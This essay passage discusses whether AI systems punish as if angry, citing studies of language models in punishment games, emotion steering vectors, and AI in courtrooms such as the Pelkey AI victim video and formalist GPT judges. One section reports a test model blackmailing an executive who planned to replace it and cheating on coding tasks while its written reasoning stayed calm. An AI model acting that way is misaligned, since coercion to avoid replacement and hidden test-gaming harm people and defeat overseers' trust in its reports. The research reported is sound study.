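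The first result counts against the expectation that people will see at once that punishing a machine is pointless. It doesn't show that they think machines suffer. Some may have wanted to condemn what happened, or thought of punishment as a way of training the machine, and others may have been lashing out in frustration without any belief about what the machine feels.

The second result suggests that people who punish want something a machine can't easily give them. Eng and Yam tested two possible explanations: people may punish to send a message and doubt that a machine has received it, or they may want the wrongdoer to suffer and doubt that a machine has suffered. The experiments by Funk, McGeer and Gollwitzer, in which people were more satisfied when an offender accepted his punishment and changed his attitude, fit the first explanation better. An experiment could separate the two by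 having a machine admit the wrong, explain it correctly and behave better from then on, while making it clear to everyone that it had felt nothing. If people were as satisfied as they would be with a human who did the same, they had wanted their message to be received. If they weren't, they may have wanted someone to suffer, or they may not have believed that anything without feelings could mean what it said.

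Eng and Yam also explored whether people left dissatisfied by punishing a machine would take it out on an innocent bystander. The worry is reasonable, since Goldberg, Lerner and Tetlock found that anger about one unpunished attacker could make students harsher toward someone else.

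## Do language models punish as if they were angry?

Machines can also punish, and a language model might do so as an angry person would, whether or not it feels anything. A company first trains the model to predict the next words in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people, and then trains it to behave as a helpful assistant. In much of that text, people get angry with cheats and try to make them suffer, and the model can't predict these people well without learning the connection between anger and punishment.

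A language model that punishes as if it were angry might be reproducing a pattern, producing angry words and harsh punishments together because they go together in human writing. Or it might have a functional emotion, a state that affects its behavior in some of the ways anger affects a person's. It is hard to tell which from a model's behavior, so some researchers have also altered models' internal states to see what happens.

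### Paying to punish an unfair split

In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) had people and language models play the same game. Two players earn 30 points together, and one of them, the divider, splits the points. The split is either equal or favours the divider, ranging from 16 points against 14 to 20 against 10. An observer with 10 points of her own then decides whether to punish the divider. To punish, she must give up between 0 and 9 points, an amount the computer sets at random. Punishment takes away everything the divider has earned but gives the other player nothing extra.

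Suppose the divider keeps 18 points and gives the other player 12. The observer has 10 points, and she can either accept the split or give up 4 of her points to take away all of the divider's. The other player keeps 12 either way. The observer meets new players in every round, so she can't benefit from changing how this divider behaves. An observer who cared only about her own points would never punish anyone.

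Each observer played 60 rounds, one for every combination of split and cost. Observers rated how pleasant or unpleasant they felt and how intense the feeling was, on scales from −100 to 100, after seeing the split and again after deciding. The main experiment had 1,017 human observers, and another 142 people took part in later ones. Liu and colleagues also tested four models: GPT-3.5 and o3-mini from the American company OpenAI, and DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They ran each model 1,017 times, each time telling it to play a person with the age, gender and questionnaire scores of one of the human observers. The 4,068 "agents" in the study are therefore runs of only four models.

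People punished more often as the split became more unfair, and less often as punishing became more expensive. The models punished more often than people did. Their rate of punishment rose sharply when the split went from equal to 16 to 14, then hardly changed as the split became more unfair. Cost also affected the models less than it affected people, and GPT-3.5 punished more when punishing cost more.

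Observers could punish a divider only by taking all his points, so they could respond in proportion only by punishing small inequalities less often. People did this, but the models mostly did not. At the extreme, an observer could give up 9 of her 10 points to take all 16 from a divider who had kept one point more than half, a punishment few retributivists would think he deserved.

The models' choices look more like the result of a rule to punish every unequal split than like anger, which comes in degrees. Liu and colleagues also suggest that the models may be falling back on a learned rule. The models may have paid less attention to cost because they had nothing to lose, whereas people had a little money at stake, with each point worth a hundredth of a Chinese yuan. But a furious person may also ignore the cost and lose all sense of proportion, so we cannot tell from the choices alone whether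 anything like anger produced them.

### What happens when a model reports its feelings

The ratings seem to be better evidence. Liu and colleagues compared them with how often observers punished unfair splits, after allowing for the cost:

| | Correlation of pleasantness with punishment | Correlation of intensity with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.19 | 0.19 |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.10 | 0.09 |
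| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.44 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.62 | 0.62 |
| o3-mini | −0.73 | 0.69 |

A correlation of −1 would mean that punishment rose in perfect step with unpleasantness. Except in GPT-3.5, the models' reports went with punishment much more closely than people's did. People and the same three models also reported a greater improvement in their feelings after punishing than after accepting the split. (The students in Carlsmith's experiment on revenge felt worse for having punished, but they gave their ratings later, not straight after the decision.)

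The characters the models were playing may explain some of this. One of the questionnaires measured how strongly people react to seeing others suffer injustice. A model playing someone with a high score may report strong feelings and punish often because both suit the character. When Liu and colleagues ran the models without character descriptions, the models' choices and reported emotions resembled people's less closely.

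To test whether emotion caused the punishment, the experimenters had people and models play without reporting their feelings. Both punished more when they had to report them. The difference was greater in GPT-3.5 and the two DeepSeek models than in people, and about the same in o3-mini as in people. Liu and colleagues call this causal evidence that models use emotion to make decisions. They also think it shows that the models did not merely inherit the link between emotion and punishment from their training text.

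In the experiment, asking a model to report its feeling makes it punish more, but this does not show that an emotion is responsible. A language model's next words depend on everything already in the conversation, including its own earlier words. Once it has written that its feeling is −70, punishment is the natural continuation, because people who say they are upset about a cheat often go on to punish him. A model could learn this pattern entirely from its training text. The request may also be a hint, since asking how someone feels about a split suggests that there is something to feel bad about.

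GPT-3.5 makes the emotional explanation harder to believe. Its reported feelings had the weakest relation to its punishments, and it reported unpleasant feelings even about equal splits. Yet asking for these reports increased its punishment more than any other model's. If emotion caused the increase, we might expect the largest increases in models whose reports were more closely related to their punishments, though a model that already punishes nearly every unfair split has little room to punish more.

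Liu and colleagues used arithmetic to check whether reporting any number makes people punish more. They asked 66 people to work out sums such as 10 + 40 and to mark the answers on the same grid that other people used for their feelings. These people punished less than the 76 who reported emotions, so attending to their feelings seems to have made people harsher. But they give the results of this control only for people. The control matters at least as much for models, because any text that a model writes before deciding may affect its decision. It would also help to have a model report how the other player probably feels. If it then punished as much as it does after reporting its own feelings, we would have little reason to think that an emotion of its own was involved.

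All four models are now old, and the newest came out in May 2025. The two that reason in writing before they answer, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were more sensitive to cost than the other two. Current models may therefore punish in a more human way, but this needs to be tested.

### Making a model angry

Goldberg, Lerner and Tetlock made students angry about one wrong and then asked them to judge another. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tried something similar with language models. In one method, they described an emotional character or situation and told the model to respond accordingly. In the other, called steering, they changed the model's activations, which are the long lists of numbers that represent each word or part of a word as the model processes text. They added a vector to these activations, another list of numbers that they had designed to represent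 an emotion such as anger.

The two methods affected the models' reasoning differently. In a gambling experiment, Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese model, never gambled when the instructions called for fear. It reasoned calmly that a frightened person would avoid the risk. When the researchers steered it towards fear, its reasoning sounded frightened, but it still considered the odds. Tak and colleagues describe this as the difference between "thinking about emotion" and "emotional thinking".

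The researchers tested blame and punishment with short stories about people who had carelessly or wrongfully harmed someone. In one, Dave sells a used car that he knows has a hidden defect, and the buyer later pays 1,000 dollars to repair it. The model rated from 1 to 5 how much it agreed that Dave should be blamed and that he should be punished severely. Several models tended to blame more and punish more harshly when the researchers steered them towards anger and let them reason before answering. Without the reasoning, the effect was weaker in some models and disappeared or reversed in others. The emotional instructions also worked less well on some models than on others.

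Tak and colleagues suggest that reasoning allows a model to rationalise the anger, even though nothing about Dave had changed. We might have expected reasoning to protect the model from irrelevant anger, since anger has less effect on how people assign blame when they expect to have to justify their judgements. If Tak and colleagues are right, the model's reasons differ from the ones Haidt describes, because they come before the verdict and help to bring it about. A simpler explanation may be that the vector affects every word, so writing several paragraphs before answering gives the vector more chances to affect the answer.

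Steering models towards disgust also reliably made them condemn people more, but the best human evidence, collected by Landy and Goodwin, suggests that disgust has almost no such effect. The models seem to have matched a common belief about disgust better than they matched how disgusted people judge, as we would expect if they had learned about emotions from what people write. The same may be true of anger, so a model's response to steering is not good evidence of how anger affects people.

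Models can also respond to emotion in a case without any steering. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule to prevent harm, for example by killing a gang's leader to save hostages. Some versions described the suffering vividly, with details such as "terrified screams". Others stressed the benefits of breaking the rule, or replaced the strangers in danger with the reader's family. Each change made most models more willing to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. Stressing the benefits had the largest effect on most models. It had the smallest effect on the 132 people surveyed, raising their willingness by 8 points, compared with about 10 for vivid descriptions and about 12 for mentioning family.

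Treadway's gruesome descriptions made people punish more harshly, but the descriptions in this experiment made models more willing to break a rule to help the victims. That looks more like sympathy than anger. A model that will break a rule to help a screaming hostage might also recommend a longer sentence for the kidnapper, but this experiment did not test sentencing.

### The emotion vectors in Claude

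A team at the AI company Anthropic has studied in more detail how a model represents emotions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) describe how they found vectors for 171 emotion words in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5:

1. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each word, on 100 topics, about a character who felt that emotion.
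2. They fed the stories back into the model, recorded its activations and averaged them for each emotion.
3. They subtracted the average for all the emotions, which left what was distinctive of anger, for example.
4. They removed patterns that also varied a great deal in emotionally neutral text.

The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user told the model how much Tylenol, a painkiller, he had taken. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, with the rest of the message unchanged, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less so. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the research, describes a user who wanted help to keep young, low-income, high-spending people using a product. The "angry" vector was active while the model reasoned about why this would be harmful, a reaction we would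 call indignation in a person.

Sofroniew and colleagues also asked the model to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64. It strongly preferred "be trusted with something important to someone" to helping someone defraud elderly people of their savings. When they activated the "hostile" vector while the model was reading an activity's description, the activity's score fell by an average of 303 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rank chess players. On the usual version of that scale, a model that had chosen an activity half the time would now choose it about 15 per cent of the time. The experiment resembles the one in which Wheatley and Haidt used hypnosis to attach disgust to a word, because in both the description stays the same while the reaction to it changes.

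Steering also affected more serious behaviour. In one test, an early, unreleased version of Anthropic's model acted as an assistant in a company's email system and learned that the company was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. In tests like this, it blackmailed someone 22 per cent of the time. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that the rate rose to 72 per cent when researchers amplified the "desperate" vector and suppressed "calm", and fell to zero when they did the reverse.

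Anthropic reports that moderate steering towards anger also increased blackmail. When the steering was strong, the model instead revealed the affair to the whole company, which left it with nothing to threaten the executive with. This is rather like revenge, since it hurt him and did the model no good, but it may only show that strong steering makes a model act rashly. Blackmail is also not punishment, and an executive who plans to replace the model has not obviously wronged it.

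In another test, the model had to write programs to meet requirements that it could not honestly satisfy. Steering it towards desperation made it cheat more, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. This is another reason to be cautious about the ratings in the punishment game, since a model that reports no anger may still be influenced by something like anger. A model may also write that it is furious when no such state is active.

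Sofroniew and colleagues say that none of this implies that Claude feels anything, and they found no evidence of a lasting emotional state. The vectors mostly represent whichever emotion matters for the words the model is reading or writing at the moment. If it writes a story about a furious man, its "angry" vector may be active until the story ends. The model can still look back at earlier parts of the conversation, so an insult near the beginning may influence a much later reply. The auditor, by contrast, is still angry when she goes home in the evening. The model is more like a man with no memory who keeps a diary and gets angry with the carer again each time he reads about her.

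### Is that enough for an emotion?

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross think an emotion does two things: it interprets a situation and reorganises how the mind deals with it. They do not think it requires a body, a face or even conscious feeling. They accept that Claude's vectors do some of the interpreting. But in human brains, the pattern of activity for an emotion such as fear or anger seems to vary with the person and the occasion, so they suspect that a consistent "angry" vector represents the idea of anger rather than the emotion.

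This objection is not very strong. The method averages over 1,200 stories, which hides the differences between them, so it would probably find a consistent vector even if no two angry episodes were alike. The vector's existence therefore doesn't show that the model's anger is uniform or that the vector is more than an idea.

Their objection about reorganisation is more serious. A frightened person attends to the threat, decides faster and gets ready to run. An angry person becomes more ready to confront people and more sensitive to breaches of norms, and stays that way for a while. Goldenberg and Gross say that nothing similar happens in a model, which goes through the same fixed series of computations for each word, and that an emotion vector affects the result just as any other part of the context would.

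A model runs a fixed series of computations, but its activations help to determine which earlier words it draws on, so steering it towards anger could make it focus on the divider's greed and ignore the cost of punishing him. Goldenberg and Gross can reply that somebody has to show that this happens and that it lasts. Researchers could also test for indignation more directly by changing one fact at a time, as Sofroniew and colleagues did with the Tylenol. If the "angry" vector was active while a model processed the story about the carer, its activity should fall when the story added that the money was a gift, or that she had apologised and paid it back.

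Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, accepts that Claude's vectors influence its behaviour, but thinks that a system needs three further things before its emotions can form a character. First, something has to be at stake for it. A robot with a failing battery has to deal with the problem, whereas a model can ignore a statement that its battery is low. Second, it needs a past that changes how it reacts, since resentment "carries a remembered injury". Looking things up in a record of old conversations is not enough. Third, it needs a model of itself that connects this past to lasting values. Zare cites evidence that the values language models express become less stable as a conversation gets longer, which would be a serious fault in anyone hearing a long trial.

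Resentment seems to require these conditions. If you cheat a model on Monday and no trace of it remains on Tuesday, the model can't hold a grudge. Indignation requires less, since the auditor could feel it on behalf of a stranger. A system with no past and nothing at stake might come closer to indignation than to resentment. But it would still have to care about the norm, and a concern for justice that ended with each conversation would be very limited.

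### What a vector's name proves

The argument so far depends on an "angry" vector representing anger. Researchers name vectors after the text or instructions they used to make them, and the name can be misleading.

Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, made one steering vector for Kantian ethics and another for utilitarianism. They made the Kantian vector by comparing a model's activations when they told it to apply Kantian ethics with its activations when they asked only for a decision and reasons. They made the utilitarian vector the same way, then used both to steer three models' answers to moral dilemmas. Another model scored how far each answer applied each theory.

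Telling a model to be Kantian raised its Kantian score and lowered its utilitarian one. Steering it with the Kantian vector did not do this, and instead changed both scores in much the same way as the utilitarian vector did. When the steering was weaker, the two vectors produced word-for-word identical answers in between a fifth and more than half of the pairs, although in one model this was mostly because neither vector had changed anything. Xu and Sun found that both vectors consisted largely of a general request to apply some ethical theory, which someone who tested only the Kantian vector might have mistaken for something specifically Kantian.

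Emotion vectors may be less vulnerable to this. When Xu and Sun made vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, each moved the answers towards its own tone, and an emotion is probably more like a tone than an ethical theory. Sofroniew and colleagues also subtracted the average of all 171 emotions, which removes what they all share but not what anger shares only with fear and sadness. The main difference among their vectors was between pleasant and unpleasant emotions, so some of the "angry" vector's effect may come from unpleasantness in general.

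The experiments by Tak and colleagues may have the same problem. Angry people tend to give less to welfare recipients and sad people tend to give more, but steering a model towards either emotion made it give more. Tak and colleagues suggest that their anger vector may have mixed anger at a person with moral outrage. Before concluding that anger makes a model punish Dave more harshly, we would want to know whether vectors for sadness and fear have the same effect.

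Even a vector specific to anger might not affect moral judgements in particular. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) searched 14 models for the components that determine whether a model judges, for example, stealing medicine for a dying child to be morally "justified" or "wrong". They found such components, but the same ones mattered just as much when the models judged whether a remark was rude, a shortcut unwise or a mural ugly. The models could still tell these standards apart. When they were asked what kind of matter was at issue, their preferred answer matched that of human judges between 81 and 92 per cent of the time.

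This suggests a way to test any claim that a model punishes out of anger. The researchers could steer the model towards anger, then ask it to sentence the carer and to mark a badly painted mural. If it gave a longer sentence and a lower mark, the vector might only have made it harsher about everything. A longer sentence with no change in the mark would be better evidence of something like indignation, especially if the vector had no effect on the sentence when they told the model that the money was a gift.

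## Would a court without feelings judge better?

Someone who thinks no machine could have a sense of justice might still prefer to be sentenced by one. A defendant mostly wants the court to get the law and the facts right and to treat her as it treats everyone else. Feelings can interfere with this because they vary from judge to judge and from week to week.

### Football and young offenders

In 2018 the economists Ozkan Eren and Naci Mocan published a study comparing juvenile court sentences in Louisiana between 1996 and 2012 with the results of Louisiana State University's (LSU) football team. In the week after the team lost a game it was expected to win, judges gave young offenders longer sentences. Unexpected wins made no difference, and neither did losses in games expected to be close. The effect came from judges who had earned their bachelor's degrees at LSU, and it was larger for Black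 defendants.

Nobody measured how the judges felt, so Eren and Mocan inferred their disappointment from the score. But it is hard to think of another reason why one university's graduates would become harsher after its team lost. Some real judges therefore seem to be swayed by their moods, like the judge who quarrels with her husband at breakfast. They aren't lenient enough in good weeks to offset the added harshness.

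A program doesn't support a football team, but if it learned to sentence from those same records, it would learn from the harsh weeks along with the others, and it might keep being harder on Black teenagers regardless of the football results.

A judge's disappointment about football is irrelevant to the defendant, and nobody defends letting it affect a sentence. Her pity for a victim is about the case, so it is less obvious that she should ignore it.

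### The video of Christopher Pelkey

In November 2021 Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road rage confrontation near Phoenix, Arizona. A jury convicted him of manslaughter. At the sentencing hearing in May 2025, after friends and relatives had spoken, Pelkey's sister Stacey Wales played a video in which an AI-generated likeness of her brother read the court a statement she had written. Speaking as Pelkey, the likeness told Horcasitas that the two men could have been friends in another life, and that Pelkey believed in forgiveness.

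Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) reports that the judge, Todd Lang, said "I loved that AI" and called the forgiveness genuine. The defence had asked for seven years and the prosecution for nine. Lang gave Horcasitas ten and a half, the most he could give because the prosecution had alleged no aggravating factors.

On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction, threw out the sentence and ordered a new sentencing hearing. *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (Gault, 2026) reports that the court agreed with Horcasitas that the video carried "undue emotional weight". But according to Bot Mutiny's fuller account, that phrase comes from Horcasitas's argument, and the court itself objected that the video was unreliable. The video showed nothing that had happened, and it presented what the sister imagined as what her brother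 thought. The court wrote that it "erases the interpretive distance" between the family's belief about what he would have said and his own voice. Because Horcasitas had not objected at the hearing, the court could only consider whether there had been a fundamental error. It found one, because Lang's reliance on the video made the sentencing fundamentally unfair. KJZZ's *AI video of his victim played during trial* (2026) reports that prosecutors are appealing to the state's Supreme Court.

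So the court did not tell judges to ignore their feelings. ABC15's *Arizona appeals court throws out sentence* notes that it allowed the real footage of Pelkey that Wales had included. The court also compared the video with photographs from an earlier case of a murdered police officer's children at his grave. Those photographs came close to being unfair, but they recorded a real moment. Wales says she is ready to read the likeness's words aloud at the new hearing. A grieving sister may move the judge as much as the video did, but he will at least know that he is listening to her.

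Adam Smith's spectator resents a killing on the victim's behalf by imagining what the dead man would feel if he knew of it. Wales had already done this imagining for Lang. Smith also noticed that spectators grow angrier with an offender when the victim is patient out of kindness, which might explain how a message of forgiveness could contribute to the longest sentence available. This is only a guess, and the appeals court said the record does not show precisely how the video affected the sentence, though it had no doubt that the video played a role.

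Wales does not think it was wrong to move the judge. She told KJZZ that her job was to humanise her brother: "So for it to be said that this was too emotional, good." She has a point, because Horcasitas could speak for himself and Pelkey could not. A judge who has no sense of what the dead man was like may underestimate the loss his killer caused. But photographs or home videos could also have shown what Pelkey was like, without attributing words to him that he never said. According to CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video*, Horcasitas's lawyer also complained that there had been no meaningful opportunity to rebut the AI video's content.

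### Judges who follow the law

A court without feelings would not have loved the video, but whether it would have judged better depends partly on what it would have done instead. Two experiments by Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago give some idea of what that might be.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated an experiment that other researchers had run with 31 US federal judges. The judges decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. Some read about a sympathetic defendant and others an unsympathetic one, and the lower court's decision either agreed with precedent (earlier rulings on the same question) or conflicted with it. A judge who simply applies the law should be influenced by the precedent but not by sympathy for the defendant.

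OpenAI's model GPT-4o did this, as had a group of law students. The federal judges did the opposite, since the sympathetic portrait influenced them. Posner and Saran tried various instructions to make the model judge more like a human, with little success. They call it a "formalist" judge, meaning it applies the rules without considering whether the result is fair.

In a second paper, *Silicon Formalism*, they gave GPT-5 a case in which a man offers a friend a lift, the car crashes, and the injured friend sues. When more than one state is involved, a court must first decide which state's law to apply. The experimenters varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the court had to follow a rule or a standard. A rule might require the court to apply the law of the state where the crash occurred, while a standard might require the law of the state with the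 closest connection to the case, which leaves more room for judgement.

Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* reports that GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time. The 61 federal judges who decided the same case were much less consistent. Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann, who ran the original experiment, found at best weak evidence that the law had influenced the judges' decisions, so the judges did not clearly do better than chance. The judges were somewhat more likely to follow the law when it was a rule, but the difference was not statistically significant.

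Klerman and Spamann also found no evidence that sympathy had affected these judges. The judges in the war crimes case may have departed from the law out of kindness, but those in the accident case seem to have found the law confusing or disagreed about it. A human judge's departure from the law is therefore not always merciful, and a passenger may lose his case because of it.

Posner and Saran are nevertheless reluctant to conclude that the models are better judges. In a passage that the bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton quotes, they write that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because human judges can depart from a rule when it would lead to a bad result. They add that GPT-4o decided the war crimes appeal much as the students did, so unless we think students judge better than professionals, we have to conclude that GPT-4o judges worse. Posner asked "Would you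 want law students to be judges?" when he repeated the point in an April 2026 lecture, according to UChicago News.

Most people would not, perhaps because students know little law, are easily intimidated and have never run a trial. That doesn't mean they are worse at everything. If medical students refused to prescribe antibiotics for colds and experienced doctors gave in to patients who begged for them, we would not conclude that antibiotics cure colds.

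The ability to depart from a rule is a strength only if judges use it when the rule gives a bad result. In the war crimes case, the experimenters varied the defendant's portrayal separately from the precedent, so the law favored a sympathetic defendant no more than an unsympathetic one. His character might be a reason to shorten his sentence, but it is hard to see how it could make the lower court's reading of the law correct. The same judges would presumably have been harder on an equally deserving defendant who was dull and surly.

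Both experiments also used questions with a legally correct answer, which a judge choosing a sentence often doesn't have. Lang could lawfully have given Horcasitas seven years, nine, or ten and a half, and even a formalist would have found that the law left the choice to him. So the experiments show that models are good at applying clear law, but not how they would use discretion.

### The better advocate

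In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), Oisin Suttle of Maynooth University and David Lillis of University College Dublin chose 15 cases in which the law was unclear and at least one appeal judge had disagreed with the others. The cases came from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four language models wrote a total of 1,200 arguments, covering both sides of each case. Suttle and Lillis then gave the facts and two opposing arguments, always by different models, to another model acting as judge. They tested 20 such judges, some of which were the same model with different amounts of reasoning before answering.

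Each advocate argued a randomly chosen side of each case, so each would win about half the time if the quality of the advocacy made no difference. Suttle and Lillis measure how persuadable a judge is by how far the results depart from an even split. A judge scores 0.25 if one advocate beats another in 75 cases out of 100, and 0.5 if that advocate wins every time.

All 20 judges were persuadable. The stronger advocate typically won between 58 and 71 per cent of the time, depending on the judge. The judges differed more when the gap between the advocates was widest. The stronger advocate then won about nine times in ten in front of one version of the Chinese model DeepSeek, and about seven times in ten in front of OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

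As Suttle and Lillis stress, a judge should be somewhat persuadable, or there would be no point in hearing the parties. A low score can even be a bad sign, because a judge that could not tell good arguments from bad and decided at random would score close to zero. A small model that did almost no reasoning had the lowest score. But a party should not win because it could afford the better advocate, and these advocates won whichever side they were assigned.

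The stronger advocates may have won because they thought of better points, which a judge would be right to take into account. To test this, Suttle and Lillis let the advocates see the arguments the lawyers made in the real case. This should have helped the weaker advocates more, since they would otherwise have missed more of the good points. Most of the judges' scores changed only a little. The stronger advocates may therefore have won partly by making the same points more convincingly, though that can mean clearer logic as well as better wording.

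All 20 judges were models, so the study doesn't show whether people would have resisted the better advocates. But it is a good reason not to confuse a lack of sympathy with impartiality. GPT-5 ignored an injured passenger's misfortunes when the law was clear, and the closely related GPT-5.1 leaned towards the better advocate when the law was unclear. A poor defendant with an overworked lawyer stands to lose more from a bias towards better advocates than to gain from indifference to misfortune. The experiments with vividly described hostages also suggest that models can respond to emotional details, so a court of models might still be swayed by sympathy.

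### Mercy

Nussbaum wants people to give up most of their anger, but she does not want judges to give up emotion. In "Equity and Mercy" (1993), she adopts the Roman philosopher Seneca's idea that a merciful judge leans towards leniency because she has looked closely at how the offender came to do wrong. Nussbaum compares this judge to the reader of a novel, who follows a character's life from the inside and can still see that he behaved badly. In *Poetic Justice* (1995), she adds that the judge should feel what Adam Smith's impartial spectator feels and exclude emotions that come from her own stake in the case.

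Suppose the carer's file records only that she stole 20,000 pounds from a dependent man. The kind of judge Nussbaum describes would want to know whether she had been looking after him alone for sixteen hours a day, and what she was afraid of when she first took his card. The answers might not excuse her at all, but they might show that acting well was harder for her than it would have been for the judge.

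A court may not need to feel anything to ask these questions. A program could follow instructions to check every offender's working hours, debts and health, and to reduce the sentence accordingly. On Nussbaum's own theory of emotion, a judge who fully understood how badly things had gone for the carer, and that this mattered, would already have most of what makes up compassion. But Nussbaum also thinks that emotions concern what is important to the person who has them, and the carer's troubles might not be important to a program in that way.

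A more practical weakness of a list of questions is that its writer has to anticipate what will matter. Pity can make a magistrate notice a detail that nobody told her to look for, such as a receipt showing that the carer paid for the old man's birthday dinner the same week she robbed him. A language model doesn't need a list either, and the receipt may also affect the sentence it gives. We could test this by adding such details to some case files and not others, with no advocate mentioning them, and checking whether the model's sentences changed. If the details affected its sentences only when a lawyer pointed them out, the model would lack something that a compassionate judge has.

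Jeffrie Murphy discusses an old puzzle about mercy in *Forgiveness and Mercy*. If the carer's illness means that a year in prison would hurt her more than it would hurt a healthy woman, then justice already requires a shorter sentence, and mercy isn't needed. If she deserves a year even after the court has allowed for everything, then letting her off seems unjust, particularly to the next thief, who doesn't get the same favour. Most of what Nussbaum calls mercy is of the first kind, because it consists in seeing the offender's situation accurately, which a program could in principle do.

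The second kind of mercy is harder for a program, though perhaps not because it lacks feelings. When the old man's daughter forgives the carer, she gives up her own claim against her. A magistrate has no such claim, so when she lets the carer off out of kindness, we may wonder whether she had the right to be lenient. The same question would arise about a machine, even a compassionate one.

Nathalie Smuha of the University of Toronto uses Nussbaum's ideal to assess AI in the courts. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Smuha on Poetic Justice and Generative AI* (2026), she thinks older kinds of AI fit the ideal badly, but generative AI, which can imitate some human qualities, might help judges use their imagination if courts deployed it responsibly. She also thinks relying on it could undermine the ideal, and that the outcome depends on how people design and use the system. She suggests, among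 other things, a "frictional" design, which presumably means one that makes judges stop and think rather than giving them an answer.

This proposal leaves the feeling to a human being and uses the machine to help her imagine the people involved. A magistrate might ask a model to describe the theft as the old man would have seen it, then as the carer saw it. The Pelkey video, which was also meant to help a judge imagine someone, shows how this could go wrong. It would be safer if the model described both people, kept to the facts in the file and marked anything it invented. Even then, the magistrate might remember a moving story but forget that parts of it were invented.

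### Doubt

Sonali Chakravarti, who studies juries, worries about how guilt is decided, before the question of mercy arises. She discusses the 2026 film *Mercy*, in which an AI judge will execute a policeman unless he lowers his "guilt score" from 97.5 per cent to 92 within 90 minutes. In her view, a score like this misrepresents what jurors do. They have to consider what kind of doubt they have as well as how much, because one doubt may call for more discussion and another may mean the evidence is not good enough. She thinks weighing doubt is difficult partly for emotional reasons, since jurors know they may be about to hurt an innocent person.

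The distinction between kinds of doubt is a good one. The carer's guilt might be 95 per cent likely because one witness out of many contradicts the rest, or because nobody has checked whether the old man signed a letter giving her the money. In the second case the court should look for the letter. But a judge doesn't need feelings to see this, and a program that listed the missing evidence would be more useful than one that gave only a score.

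Dread of convicting an innocent person may make jurors examine the evidence more carefully. A juror who lies awake thinking about an innocent woman in prison is more likely to ask about a piece of evidence the next morning. A program could examine the evidence just as carefully if its designers made it treat a wrongful conviction as much worse than a wrongful acquittal, and it would not get tired on the fourth day of a trial. Dread can also hurt the defendant, since a juror may be just as frightened of freeing a man who will kill again.

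Chakravarti's other point, that a jury's verdict shows a willingness to be accountable for imposing a punishment, is harder to answer. Posner made a similar point about close cases in the lecture that UChicago News reported. If a decision comes down to a coin toss, he would rather have a person toss the coin than a language model, because people could then argue about the result. If the carer turns out to be innocent, she can reasonably want someone to face her who minds having been wrong. A machine that felt nothing could not mind, although it could explain and correct its mistake.

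But courts have never relied much on this. Chakravarti cites the legal historian James Whitman, who traces the idea of reasonable doubt to medieval Christians who were afraid to judge. Whitman suggests that requiring twelve jurors to agree comforts them by spreading the responsibility among them. Firing squads have sometimes loaded one rifle with a blank for much the same reason. We would do neither if we wanted the people who punish to feel the full weight of it.

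### Sentencing the carer

Suppose the carer says the money was a gift, and the law allows any sentence from probation to two years in prison. A court without feelings seems clearly preferable for deciding whether she stole it, provided it weighs the evidence as well as a person would. Neither the daughter's tears nor a video of her father's likeness would be evidence about what he signed. The video would be even less reliable than the one of Pelkey, because the father may have died without knowing about any theft, so anything his likeness said about it would be invented.

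The sentence is harder to decide. The carer is ill and has reformed, and ten years have passed. A magistrate who hears her coughing in the dock may pity her and choose probation. The same magistrate might give a year in prison to another carer who is just as ill but has no cough. A program would be more likely to treat the two alike if their medical reports were the same, but it might be harder on the one with the worse lawyer.

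A court could use both by asking the magistrate to write down which fact moved her. If it was the cough, she can look at the medical report and consider whether she would do the same for a sick defendant who was quiet or unpleasant. If it was the receipt for the birthday dinner, a program could search other defendants' files for similar details that their lawyers had overlooked, so her pity would help people she never met.

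Neither of them could decide from this whether to punish a woman whose suffering will do nobody any good. A formalist program would follow whatever the legislature had decided. The magistrate could disagree with the legislature, but neither her pity nor the daughter's anger would by itself show whether she was right.
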